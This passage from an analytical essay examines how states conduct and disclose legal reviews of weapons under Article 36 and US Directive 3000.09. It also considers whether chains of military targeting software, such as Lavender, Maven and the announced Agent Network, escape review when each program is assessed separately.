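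Parks also considered the bullet's effects on the body and on materials that imitate soft tissue, because a harmless purpose would not have been enough if the bullet caused unusually severe wounds. The bullet sometimes broke apart after entry, depending on factors such as its speed and how far it travelled before it began to turn sideways. But other military rifle bullets did the same, and some foreign ones broke up sooner or more severely. Parks concluded that the ammunition was lawful and that Army snipers could use it. The State Department and senior lawyers of the other services agreed.

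The evidence fitted the question well. Bullets of one design behave similarly, so testing some of them reveals a lot about the rest. Parks could also compare the bullet with ammunition already in service, whereas there is no accepted benchmark for a pipeline that nominates targets. The error rate of human staff doing the same work would be a natural candidate, but armies would first have to measure it. Parks also didn't have to establish how often snipers shoot the wrong person, because the sniper and the commander were responsible for choosing the target, a task that targeting software performs in part.

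### How legal review differs from testing

Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting data on how a system behaves and judging the data against stated criteria. During *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a design meets its specifications. In *operational testing*, typical users then operate the system under realistic conditions. *Verification* checks whether developers built the system to its specification, and *validation* checks whether it does what its users need.

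A weapon can pass T&E and fail legal review, or the reverse. For example, a nerve-gas shell that works every time might do very well in T&E, but it is illegal. A rifle that jams every tenth shot is lawful but too unreliable for an army to buy.

The legal review still depends on T&E for most of its facts about performance. Lawyers can consult the engineers, but if nobody turns a legal concern into a test requirement, there may be no data on it when the review begins. In the depot example, engineers tested whether the third program's estimate of civilian harm was accurate at the time its input data was collected. A lawyer concerned about precautions in attack would also want to know how quickly the estimate goes out of date. Engineers could easily measure that, but someone would have to request the test.

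### Directive 3000.09: who approves autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive of the same name, requires senior officials to look at legal advice and test results together for autonomous weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator can override.

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

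At the first approval, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. The officials also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

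At the second approval, reviewers need test results that assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training and a display they can readily understand. The forces must also have a way to monitor the weapon's surroundings, input data and use for changes that could lead to failures. Lawyers must have completed their review, which follows separate directives and does not replace the tests.

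Several kinds of weapon do not need these approvals. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definition, these weapons may still identify potential targets, rank them and determine when to fire. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems.

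The depot pipeline would not need senior approval, because an officer approves each strike. The directive's testing rules would apply if the pipeline counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, but not if it counted as software outside any weapon system.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to state its reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists the waiver provision as part of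 the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

### Testing, and testing again after changes

The directive's testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route they take. Each system must go through verification and validation, then realistic developmental and operational testing. Engineers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is the part of the directive most relevant to composition failures, but the directive does not explain how to look for such behaviour or how much analysis is enough.

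The directive also gives no number for acceptable risk or reliability, and the research under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for both. Developers must minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Unintended engagements include attacks that cause more civilian harm than the law of war or the commander's intent allows, so the evening strike on the depot could count as one.

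After initial operational testing, changes to a system require new tests to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The tests needed depend on the system's *operating states* and its *state transition matrix*, which describes how it can move from one state to another. For example, a drone might be able to search, track or attack, and move from tracking to attacking only after an operator confirms the target. If a software update adds a mode in which the drone follows two vehicles at once, engineers would have to test how it behaves in this new operating state. If another update lets the drone attack without waiting for confirmation, the three original states remain, but the transitions between them have changed, which may require a new operational test of the whole system.

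A system can change through learning as well as through programmers' edits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of something that could alter a system's operating state and so require new testing.

The senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon again, both before development and before it enters service, if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The Pentagon must therefore decide whether a change is substantial. That is easier for a single new feature than for a long series of small updates, none of which looks substantial by itself.

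The distinction between states and transitions would also be useful for a pipeline. In the depot example, the air force could change only the route one program's output takes to the next, leaving each program exactly as its engineers had tested it. A rule that requires new tests only when a program changes would not apply to that change. A rule that also covers transitions would at least prompt someone to ask whether the whole pipeline needs testing.

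### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews could help the rules keep pace with the technology, but they may also change a weapon's requirements while it is still in development.

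The short deadline drew criticism in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries might manipulate such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. He also called the timetable "compressed" in the letter, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

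NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text is the clearest available statement of what American policy requires, but some of its details may no longer apply.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Much of the testing under the directive depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 as an independent check on the services' own tests. The director oversees standards for realistic testing and approves operational test plans for major programmes. After initial testing, the director decides what data the services must collect and whether changes require further operational tests.

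In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. His memorandum described the functions he was cutting as redundant or non-essential and not required by law.

Operational testing continues under the order, because the services still test their own weapons and the directive requires this even for programmes that the office does not oversee. If some of the office's work merely duplicated theirs, cutting about half its staff may do less harm than it appears to. But the remaining staff must cover a growing number of AI systems that change more often than earlier weapons did, so the office will probably have to examine fewer programmes or examine each less thoroughly.

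Follow-up tests may be weakened most, because the directive leaves many of them to the director's judgement. If a supplier updates one program in a connected system, the cheapest response is to test that program alone. An independent office with enough staff could insist on testing the whole system.

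## How much of a review can outsiders see?

Outsiders can often find out how a state reviews its weapons, but they can rarely read the review of a particular weapon. The main exception is the Netherlands, which has made almost all of its reviews public since 2020. No international body checks any state's reviews, and international law does not require a state to publish them.

A state could disclose that a review took place, how the reviewers work, what they concluded and what evidence they used. States are most open about how the reviewers work. Nine described their procedures to Boulanin and Verbruggen, and the Dutch government published the decree on its commission's tasks in the official gazette (*Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik*, Staatscourant, 2014). Governments tend to give general assurances that reviews take place.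 A British minister told Parliament that all weapons entering service since 1999 had undergone a formal review. The campaign group Article 36 asked for the names of those weapons and was still waiting for an answer. States disclose their conclusions less often, and the evidence behind them least often.

### Who may read a completed review

The table shows the rules in six states. The Dutch entry is current as of 2024, and the others date from Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium.

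| State | Who may read a review | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Officials who need it for their work | Restricted, although not classified |
| Germany | Depends on the case | Domestic law |
| Netherlands | Anyone, for almost all reviews | Ministry policy since 2020, Open Government Act since 2022 |
| New Zealand | Officials, and possibly the public on request | Official Information Act 1982 |
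| Sweden | Anyone on request, unless the document is classified | Principle of public access to official documents |
| United States | The office that wrote it, and often other military lawyers | Classified, because it contains trade secrets and classified data |

When the United States exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from the weapon's legal review. A foreign defence ministry may therefore learn more about an American review than the American public does. New Zealand's armed forces began keeping an internal record of reviews only in the decade before 2017, so someone who requests an older review might get nothing.

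Outsiders who have a right to request a document may still be refused it. In *Ministry of Defence* (2022), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, considered a request for legal advice on whether a higher ceiling for the nuclear stockpile was consistent with international law. It let the ministry withhold all of the advice because the law protects confidential advice from lawyers to their clients. The advice was not a weapons review, but British weapons reviews also take the form of legal advice, so the ministry could try the same argument to withhold them, even if they contained no military secrets.

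### What the Dutch reviews contain

In 2017 the Netherlands, like Belgium, let only officials who needed a review read it. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the Dutch defence ministry's head of international law and secretary of its review commission, describes how this changed in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). In 2019 the commission advised the minister to re-examine all its past opinions for possible publication. A year later the minister was advised to release almost all of them and to publish new ones whenever possible.

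Officials can still withhold information to protect national security, relations with other states or a company's commercial interests. They can black out a sentence or move details to a classified annex rather than withhold the whole document. They can also let members of parliament read a document in confidence. Boddens Hosang recommends checking first whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already published the detail in question.

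The published opinions let outsiders judge the evidence, which is sometimes thin. In *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), the commission's working group, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, reviewed the M1156, a kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary artillery shells. The opinion lists three sources: a defence information website, an article from a trade outlet and Wikipedia. With the kit, half of all shells land within about 50 metres of the target, compared with about 260 metres for ordinary shells at maximum range. The working group reasoned that a more accurate shell makes it easier to obey the law, and approved the kit on condition that other experts assess health, safety and environmental risks. Three web pages may be enough evidence for a device that only improves the accuracy of ammunition already in use, but they would be a poor basis for approving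 a program that chooses targets.

Other opinions rest on better evidence. In its opinion on Excalibur, a more accurate guided shell, the Werkgroep used two US government reports, one from the Pentagon's operational test office. If the 2025 cuts to that office lead it to publish less, foreign reviewers could also lose evidence.

A third opinion covers APKWS, a laser-guidance unit for the rockets on Apache helicopters, and includes a warning that would be hard to guess from a description of Dutch procedure. The Werkgroep learned from a US Army memorandum that if soldiers set the unit incorrectly while loading, the guidance fails and the rocket follows a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The Werkgroep wrote that this could make the rocket indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful. It noted that a review does not normally cover incompetent use, but made approval conditional on safeguards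 to ensure that soldiers make the settings carefully and check them. An army that buys the same unit can now read this and add a similar check.

A published review can still omit information that outsiders need to check it. The Werkgroep's opinion on FAP and KETF ammunition, two types of shell that break into tungsten fragments, cites 15 sources and explains why four prohibitions do not apply. Its last paragraph allows publication only without the chemical information, to protect the producer. The public text names metals such as nickel and cobalt but does not give their proportions. The reviewers wrote that nickel's health and environmental risks depend strongly on the composition, so an outside toxicologist could follow their argument but not fully check it.

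### An error that outsiders can find

An older Dutch opinion, available on a Gelderland provincial website, shows what outsiders can do when they have the measurements too. It covers the FN-303, a compressed-air launcher that the military police wanted for riot control. The Dutch research organisation TNO had fired 39 projectiles at imitation skin, and one tore it. That shot came from three metres, the minimum distance the police planned to allow. Only nine of the 39 shots were fired from there, so the tear rate at that distance was one in nine.

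The commission then calculated whether the impact was strong enough to tear skin. At three metres, a projectile weighing 8.5 grams hit at 87 metres per second, with an energy of about 32 joules. In the Werkgroep's opinion on the FN-303, the commission divided this by the projectile's diameter of 1.8 centimetres and reported 18 joules per square centimetre, below TNO's threshold of 22. It should have divided by the projectile's cross-sectional area, which gives about 13.

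The mistake overstated the projectile's danger by that measure, so it did no harm. The commission also calculated a second figure, using the area correctly, which exceeded the Dutch police purchasing body's threshold of 10 joules per square centimetre. The commission still considered the risk of torn skin very small, although not zero at short range. Readers can judge this conclusion only because the document gives the speeds, formulas and thresholds.

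The commission also acknowledged that it lacked the data and capacity to calculate the risk of internal injury, and relied on published studies instead. It ruled out using the launcher against visibly pregnant women and people who looked younger than 12 or older than 65. Someone who knew only that the commission had approved the weapon with conditions would not know that it had not calculated the risk of internal injury, one of the main medical questions.

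### What questions to the British government revealed

In Britain, outsiders' questions have revealed more about whether reviews took place than about what they contained. The best-known case concerns Charm-3, a tank round made of depleted uranium, a dense and slightly radioactive metal. Nick Harvey, then armed forces minister, told Parliament that a ministry review had found such weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, but the review did not exist. Harvey apologised for the error, which he said he had made in good faith, according to Physics Today's *UK minister sorry for misleading Parliament over depleted uranium* (2011) and the Guardian report that Article 36 quotes.

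Charm-3 entered service before the duty to review applied to Britain, so Britain had not broken its treaty obligation. Harvey nevertheless ordered a review as a special case. Campaigners and parliamentarians asked for openness about it in a letter, which Article 36 published as *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews*. In a written statement to Parliament in July 2012, Harvey (2012) reported the review's conclusion that British forces were capable of using the round lawfully in an international armed conflict. This wording is compatible with either a thorough or a very superficial study of the long-term health risks, which were the campaigners' main concern.

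In response to an information request, the UK Ministry of Defence later confirmed that it had never conducted an Article 36 review of another group of weapons, its nuclear warheads (*Information regarding Article 36 reviews of new weapons*, 2020). This is because the UK declared when it joined the Protocol that the new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons. Admitting that there is no review discloses no performance data, which may be why governments can answer this kind of question more easily.

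### Why no international body checks reviews

Because the proposal for an international monitoring body failed in the 1970s, each state still decides for itself whether its weapons are lawful. Other states have no formal way to object to a review and often cannot know that one is taking place.

Such a body would have faced serious practical problems. To judge a weapon independently, it would have needed performance data that states keep even from their allies. If it had relied on each state's own summary, it could have checked the state's reasoning but not the facts behind it. And since states have joined different treaties, it would sometimes have had to give two states different answers about the same weapon.

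Article 84 of the Protocol requires its parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024) reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, pointed this out at a United Nations meeting in October 2024. The duty covers texts like the Dutch decree on the review commission, but not the commission's opinions on particular weapons.

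The ICRC has also recommended that states consider telling others when a weapon fails a review. In an April 2016 briefing paper, Article 36 found no evidence that any state had done so. If one army's reviewers reject a product because of a hidden fault, another army may buy it without knowing about the fault.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that reviews inherently deal with classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them, and that national security would always limit openness. An enemy who knows a weapon's weaknesses can exploit them. Suppose a published review showed that the depot pipeline's identification program mistakes trucks under a certain type of netting for market stalls. The enemy could protect its trucks with that netting. If the air force responded by distrusting the "market stall" label, real stalls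 would also be in greater danger.

Manufacturers also have reasons to want secrecy, since a review may describe their production methods or ingredients. A government that buys weapons abroad may be unable to publish what it knows about them, because the seller's government can insist that the information stay classified.

Boddens Hosang accepts these reasons but thinks they apply to less information than people assume. Manufacturers advertise their weapons, and procurement notices and the specialist press reveal much of the rest. An army's ownership of a weapon is also usually less sensitive than its plans for using it in a particular operation, which a review does not address. This argument is convincing for the artillery kit, which at least four countries use, but weaker for targeting software. Manufacturers are unlikely to advertise the software's error rates, and a weakness in one copy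 is present in every copy, so officials would probably have to black out much more of the review.

Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether a review was rigorous. According to the campaign group Article 36, the British government said for years that it had carefully weighed the military usefulness of cluster munitions against the risks to civilians. The group cites a Landmine Action report that found officials had made no effort to find out what those risks were. Both groups campaigned against the weapons, so their account is not neutral, but a published assessment would have allowed the government to refute it.

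Governments disclose so little about their reviews that even the number of states conducting them is uncertain. In an April 2016 paper, Article 36 put it at fewer than 30, while later estimates are fewer than 20.

### Would openness about method be enough?

Several proposals would have states explain how they conduct reviews while keeping the results secret. Goussac and Liivoja, who are preparing a guide to good practice with four other researchers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that such explanations would build confidence between states, and suggest including them in international initiatives on military AI. The ICRC was already updating its guide in 2016 to support the exchange of procedures. France has promoted discussion of best practices, and in 2024 it co-hosted one event with Japan and Brazil and another with Australia.

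States have made some progress in sharing their review procedures. Britain invited 14 states to compare their procedures at a forum in 2015, and the UN's disarmament office planned to open an online portal for information on legal reviews in 2025. Published procedures give governments a model for setting up a review. They also help critics find gaps, such as the lack of a permanent seat for a software specialist in the nine states SIPRI surveyed.

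But a description of the procedure cannot show whether officials followed it competently, or at all, for a particular weapon. Britain had a formal review system when Harvey cited a review that did not exist. A public list of completed reviews with their dates would have exposed the mistake immediately, without revealing anything about the ammunition. By contrast, finding the faulty calculation for the FN-303 required the data and the formulas.

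Critics therefore also ask for openness about results. Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic compared weapons reviews with the rules for medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Their initial findings suggested that states should consider publishing some results and involving independent bodies in enforcement. The Dutch experience supports publishing some results, at least for conventional munitions. Boddens Hosang, who helps run the Dutch system, thinks its benefits far outweigh any concerns.

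Even a short public record could show whether lawyers had reviewed how the programs in a pipeline work together. Suppose the air force announced that it had reviewed all four programs in the depot example. That could be true even if the lawyers had examined each program separately and never looked at how the harm estimate reached the scheduler. A published procedure would not show whether they had, but a list of what each review covered would, and the list could omit error rates.

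## Does a chain of targeting software have to be reviewed at all?

Article 36 is better read as requiring parties to the Protocol to review software that helps their forces choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision. States have not agreed on this reading. The United States, which is not a party, mainly reviews weapons, weapon systems and cyber tools. Even under the broad reading, lawyers can review every program in a chain, or decide that some need no review, without anyone examining how the programs work together.

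### Three ways software can fall under Article 36

Software can be part of a weapon, it can be a means of warfare, or it can change how forces fight so much that they have adopted a new method.

Buchan counts a component as part of a weapon if it forms an "integral element" of the weapon, a test that comes from a joint Dutch and Swiss paper. Radars, sensors and software meet the test if they are critical to enabling an attack. The software that steers a missile clearly does, because the missile could not be guided to its target without it. A program that put the target on a list the day before is a harder case, because the missile would work just as well if an analyst had picked the target instead.

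Buchan thinks this boundary has little practical importance for states that also review means of warfare, because a component outside the weapon system will probably count as a means anyway. McClelland defines a means as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to fight, which could include software. Boulanin and Verbruggen apply this definition to surveillance systems, which they think need a review if they collect and process information for targeting. By this standard, an image-analysis program needs a review if it supplies target lists, but not if it only measures flood damage.

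Software can also be a new method of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that decision-support software built into a weapon platform is a means of warfare, while software that influences how forces use their weapons is a method. Buchan says a method must be a "structural" way of using a weapon. An air force that uses a program to plan every strike has arguably changed its method, whereas an officer who consults the program once has not.

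### British and American definitions

The UK Ministry of Defence has published a list of equipment that needs a legal review. It includes sights, laser designators, target acquisition equipment, data links and "software used for processing target data". The list is not exhaustive, and the lawyers advise in cases of doubt. The identification program in the depot example fits the software description exactly. The scheduling program probably does too, because it takes in a list of targets, although its buyers might think of it as logistics software.

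American definitions have focused on the parts that do the damage. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, defined a weapon by its intended effect of injuring, destroying or disabling enemy personnel or property. A weapon system also included components that the weapon needed to operate, but only if they had a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which a targeting program does not have. The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) has since replaced that regulation, so the wording may have changed.

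The US Air Force treats cyber capabilities as a separate category from weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says* describes the service's 2011 rule. Lawyers had to review software intended to disrupt or destroy an adversary's computer systems, data or activities, but not software meant solely to give access to an adversary's data. A program that sorts drone images does nothing to the enemy's computers, so the rule would not have covered it. The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) revised the definitions but kept the two categories. A separate Air Force policy directive added weapon systems to the items that need a review, which gives lawyers some room to look beyond the munition.

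The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI that its policy contains no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare. In practice, lawyers who review a weapon often consider any new method proposed for using it, and legal advisers check senior commanders' plans and rules of engagement. American lawyers may therefore encounter a targeting program, but perhaps only when advising on an operation that already uses it.

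### Klonowska, Buchan and Copeland on decision-support software

Klonowska (2022), of the Asser Institute, objects to the common term "weapons review" because it suggests that Article 36 covers only weapons. She argues that the drafters left the terms open so that states could not evade the rule by inventing tools that fell outside a definition. She also points out that many states already review code for cyber operations that causes harm only indirectly, through a chain of effects. Software that recommends targets can also lead to harm indirectly.

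Klonowska proposes four questions for deciding whether an item needs a review:

1. Could its use break international law?
2. Will it be an integral part of critical military decisions, such as the choice of targets?
3. Does it interpret, translate or filter information before a person sees it?
4. Do the forces intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

A drone's video feed only displays information, so it would not need a review, but software that compares faces in that feed with a database of suspects would. Klonowska imagines such software misidentifying some women. An army might run it alongside operations to improve its accuracy, but the same error rate would be highly problematic once the software's recommendations became integral to targeting decisions.

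Her question about legality is a less useful filter than the other three, because a lawyer often cannot tell whether a program risks breaking the law without doing much of the review that the question is supposed to trigger.

Buchan reaches a similar result with a simpler test, under which decision-support software is a means of warfare if it informs the targeting process, for example by helping people identify enemy forces. This holds even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps the terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not qualify.

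That distinction is hard to apply because a map also helps a planner decide where to strike, and the detection program in the depot example, which locates buildings and vehicles, does much of what a map does. Whether a program needs review depends on how the forces will use its output, and the officials who buy it may not know that yet.

In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, starts instead with the functions a system performs. A traditional review normally leaves the targeting rules to the commander, so it misses the main legal risk if an autonomous weapon carries out part of the targeting itself. Copeland therefore proposes an additional "functional review". The reviewer identifies each function that the targeting rules govern, decides what standard it must meet, and examines how the system performs it in realistic scenarios.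 The scenarios vary in terrain, weather and tactical situation because the system may perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The reviewer also decides how much human control lawful use requires. The Australian forces added this step to their internal guide and planned in March 2024 to try it out over the following 12 to 24 months.

Copeland wrote about autonomous weapons, and the first step in his procedure is still to determine whether something is a weapon, means or method under the state's own definition. So the procedure does not by itself bring decision-support software under review. But it would suit a pipeline well, because a legally regulated function can extend over several programs. In the depot example, judging whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable depends on the estimate, the time of the strike and the officer's decision. A reviewer who followed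 that function from start to finish would have to examine the link between the third and fourth stages, where the morning estimate went out of date.

### The case for a narrower reading

Blanchard and Bruun consider it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems, especially components such as critical software. They find that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically. There are serious arguments for leaving much of this software out of review.

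One argument against requiring review comes from the history of the terms. Lawyers long treated "means of warfare" as roughly a synonym for weapons, and "methods" as the ways of using them. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland said that what else counts as a means is open to debate. A government that keeps the older meaning can argue that it never agreed to review software that injures no one.

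Another argument against requiring review is that targeting software only advises on the use of force. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes software that informs a decision to use force from an autonomous weapon, which engages the target itself and is therefore subject to the rules on weapons. Sari does not argue that decision-support software is exempt from review, but the distinction supports that argument. It also weakens Klonowska's comparison with cyber operations, because malicious code can run through its chain of effects without further approval, whereas an officer can reject a recommendation.

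Mei Ching Liu raises the problem of dual use in *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Forces could reprogram a system that finds targets to search for missing people or organise humanitarian aid, both of which serve obligations under IHL. This makes it difficult to say which uses bring the software under Article 36. Liu still wants states to extend the article to cover software that forces could use for targeting.

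Weather forecasts, personnel databases and even spreadsheets can influence the choice of a target. If lawyers had to review all of them, they would have less time for the programs that matter most.

These arguments justify a threshold, but not a general exemption. Asking whether software interprets information, as Klonowska does, would already exclude most spreadsheets and video feeds. Reviewers already deal with dual-use items, such as a lorry that can carry either rockets or flour, by judging their expected use. A government that buys a program to nominate targets knows how it expects to use it. The older reading of "means" also makes the word nearly redundant alongside "weapon".

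The argument from human control is the most important, and its strength depends on how much control the person has. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. An operator decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, while the system engages it independently in "auto-fire" mode, so changing the setting turns decision support into an autonomous weapon. In their view, an operator who passively approves recommendations can have the same effect in practice. It would be strange if a state could avoid a review by adding an operator who almost never rejects a recommendation.

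### Iron Dome as one continuous chain

Buchan regards Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a single weapon system because an uninterrupted chain connects identifying a target with engaging it. According to Buchan, Iron Dome identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit a populated area and works out when it can intercept them safely, given the falling debris. It then decides whether to engage and adjusts the interceptor's course in flight.

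A reviewer who agreed would examine the prediction software together with the interceptor and might find, for example, that the software predicts impact points accurately but uses an outdated map of where people live. Under the Army's 1979 definition, a reviewer might have looked only at the interceptor, because a prediction does not damage anything.

Israel does not appear to have said publicly whether it reviewed Iron Dome. A footnote in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, notes that one might question whether defensive tools like Iron Dome need a review. This doubt seems weak, because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence.

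In June 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons circulated a draft with similar language, which Sari quotes. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons together with "functionally integrated technological components", provided that the whole can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. This wording treats the connected parts as one system, which is what a review of a pipeline needs. But it would not cover the depot pipeline, because an officer approves each strike.

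Buchan's reasoning has a similar side effect. Adding human approval may well make a system safer, but it can also make it less likely that anyone reviews the whole system. Suppose engineers required a person to approve each Iron Dome interception. The chain would no longer be uninterrupted, so a lawyer might treat the interceptor as a weapon and the prediction software as a separate means of warfare.

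### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes from journalists. The Guardian reported on Gospel in December 2023, and +972 Magazine described Lavender in April 2024. Gospel combines large amounts of data to nominate buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender does much the same for suspected members of armed groups. Blanchard and Bruun write that Where's Daddy?, the program that tracks people to their homes, reportedly relies on mobile phone locations.

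According to Liu's RSIS commentary, the Israeli military describes Lavender as a tool for organising and cross-referencing intelligence sources, which makes it sound more like a database than a program that picks targets. This difference matters less for Article 36 than for public debate. Lavender would be a means of warfare under Buchan's test on either description, because cross-referencing intelligence to identify possible targets is still processing information for targeting. A database would have a good claim to be exempt from review only if it just stored and displayed records.

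Liu writes that little is known about how the Israeli military treats the output of Gospel and Lavender when carrying out attacks, and that it is unclear whether anyone misused the systems in breach of the targeting rules. Journalists' sources and the military's own statements are not enough to establish how carefully analysts checked each recommendation.

It is also unclear whether Israel, which Article 36 does not bind, reviewed any of these programs before using them. Buchan regards all three as means of warfare, which implies that a party to the Protocol would have to review them.

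Reviewing each program separately might not be enough. The obvious things to check are whether the people Lavender marks belong to an armed group and whether the location from Where's Daddy? is correct. Both programs could be accurate, and together they would still steer attacks towards homes, where families are likely to be present. A lawyer who saw only Lavender would have little reason to consider that. If an army regularly uses the two programs this way, their combination may be a method of warfare that needs its own review.

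Liu also describes two less well-known Israeli systems. Fire Factory allegedly takes targets that officers have already authorised, calculates the munitions and proposes a schedule of air strikes, much like the fourth stage of the depot pipeline. Fire Weaver sends target information to deployed weapons and chooses the most suitable one. Armies normally have different people approve a target and fire at it, but Liu argues that Fire Weaver's design merges the two steps. It could therefore count as part of a weapon system, while Fire Factory's status is as uncertain as Lavender's. An Israeli military statement implies that people remain involved in Fire Weaver's decisions, but Liu doubts this because of the system's design.

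### Agent Network

The US Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises an earlier description of the project, which was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", a range that covers most of the targeting cycle. In the Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will turn intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners.

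Agent Network builds on software that already connects several steps. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users of Palantir's Maven system can select a target that AI has detected and compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. They can then order the attack and watch its effects in the same interface. Stanley (2026), the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, testified to Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

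The department promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight of Agent Network, and respect for US legal and ethical obligations, but it did not mention a legal weapons review. It may have conducted one without saying so, because American reviews are usually classified. But officials could also decide that the network needs no review because it is neither a weapon nor part of a weapon system. According to the announcement, it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That decision would also put it outside Directive 3000.09.

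Software that narrows the list of targets does part of the selecting, even if a commander makes the final choice. Sari points out that in military doctrine, staff select targets gradually, applying operational and legal criteria to reduce a large pool of candidates. If software reduces 5,000 buildings to 20 options, it has excluded 4,980 before the commander sees the screen.

It may also be hard to say what a lawyer should review. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network describes wide enthusiasm for letting staff across the department build their own agents. The official says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all is nearly impossible. Richard and colleagues add that agents may choose their own data sources and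 tools while running, and that developers may add further agents after certification. The chain that produces a recommendation may therefore differ from the one that lawyers or engineers examined, even a day earlier.

### Who reviews the chain?

Even a fixed chain can go unreviewed if a state reviews software one purchase at a time. Suppose the air force in the depot example bought its four programs from different companies over three years. The table shows one plausible outcome.

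| Program | How the buyers described it | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mapping and image analysis | Recorded that it needed no review |
| Identification | Target recognition | Reviewed and approved it as a means of warfare |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Protection of civilians during attacks | Reviewed and approved it as a means of warfare |
| Scheduling | Logistics | Recorded that it needed no review |

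Each decision would have been reasonable when the lawyers made it. The detection program looked like mapping software, which Buchan would also exclude from review. The scheduling program might originally have planned only transport flights. Nobody would have reviewed the officer at the fifth stage as equipment, and the summary on the officer's screen did not exist yet.

A year later, staff at a headquarters connect the programs and begin to use them for strikes, without a purchase that would prompt a review. The British rules offer some protection, because their list of equipment includes data links and a change in a system's use requires another review. Even when British lawyers record a "non-review", they consider whether the new equipment affects a related system. But when they examined the scheduling program, it was not yet related to anything in the targeting process.

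The US Air Force's 2018 rules would help less. Its lawyers review a weapon or cyber capability when the program office responsible for it asks them to. Each of the four programs might have such an office, but no office would be responsible for the connection between them. The rules also call for a review if forces want to use a weapon in a way that was not reasonably contemplated in earlier reviews. That would not help, because earlier reviewers would have expected forces to drop an ordinary bomb on a supply depot.

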